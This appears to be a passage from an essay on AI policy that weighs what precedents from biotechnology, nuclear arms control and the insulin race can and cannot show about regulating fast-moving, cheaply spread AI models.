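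The speed of AI progress alone changes what the biotechnology precedents imply. The length of the tasks that AI models can complete has recently doubled about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double about twice during a pause as long as the one before Asilomar, and more than thirteen times in the four years NIH took to exempt K-12. A regulator who adjusted AI rules as slowly as NIH did would be writing them for models that had long been obsolete.

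Cost determines how many people a rule has to reach. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex facilities, while AI models spread cheaply once released. Secrecy determines whether rivals can tell who has stopped work. University biologists in the 1970s wanted to publish their results, so anyone who broke the pause would have struggled to benefit without being noticed. An AI company can use an unreleased model for months without outsiders knowing.

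A comparison can still be useful when the technologies differ, especially as a warning. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under international control. One study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei's proposal that democratic countries agree on AI limits before approaching authoritarian ones could meet the same objection. RAND's strategy for mirror life is less open to that objection because the United States would approach China at the start.

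Historical comparisons rarely show what would have happened without a safety measure. Comparing competitors within one technology comes closer because more of the other conditions are the same. In the insulin race, Harvard and Genentech pursued the same product in the same years under different rules, so historians can reasonably estimate what the rules changed, although Genentech also had a different method and a stronger commercial focus. Comparing countries is harder still when their success affects which rules they accept, as may have happened with the GM crop exporters that stayed outside the Cartagena Protocol.
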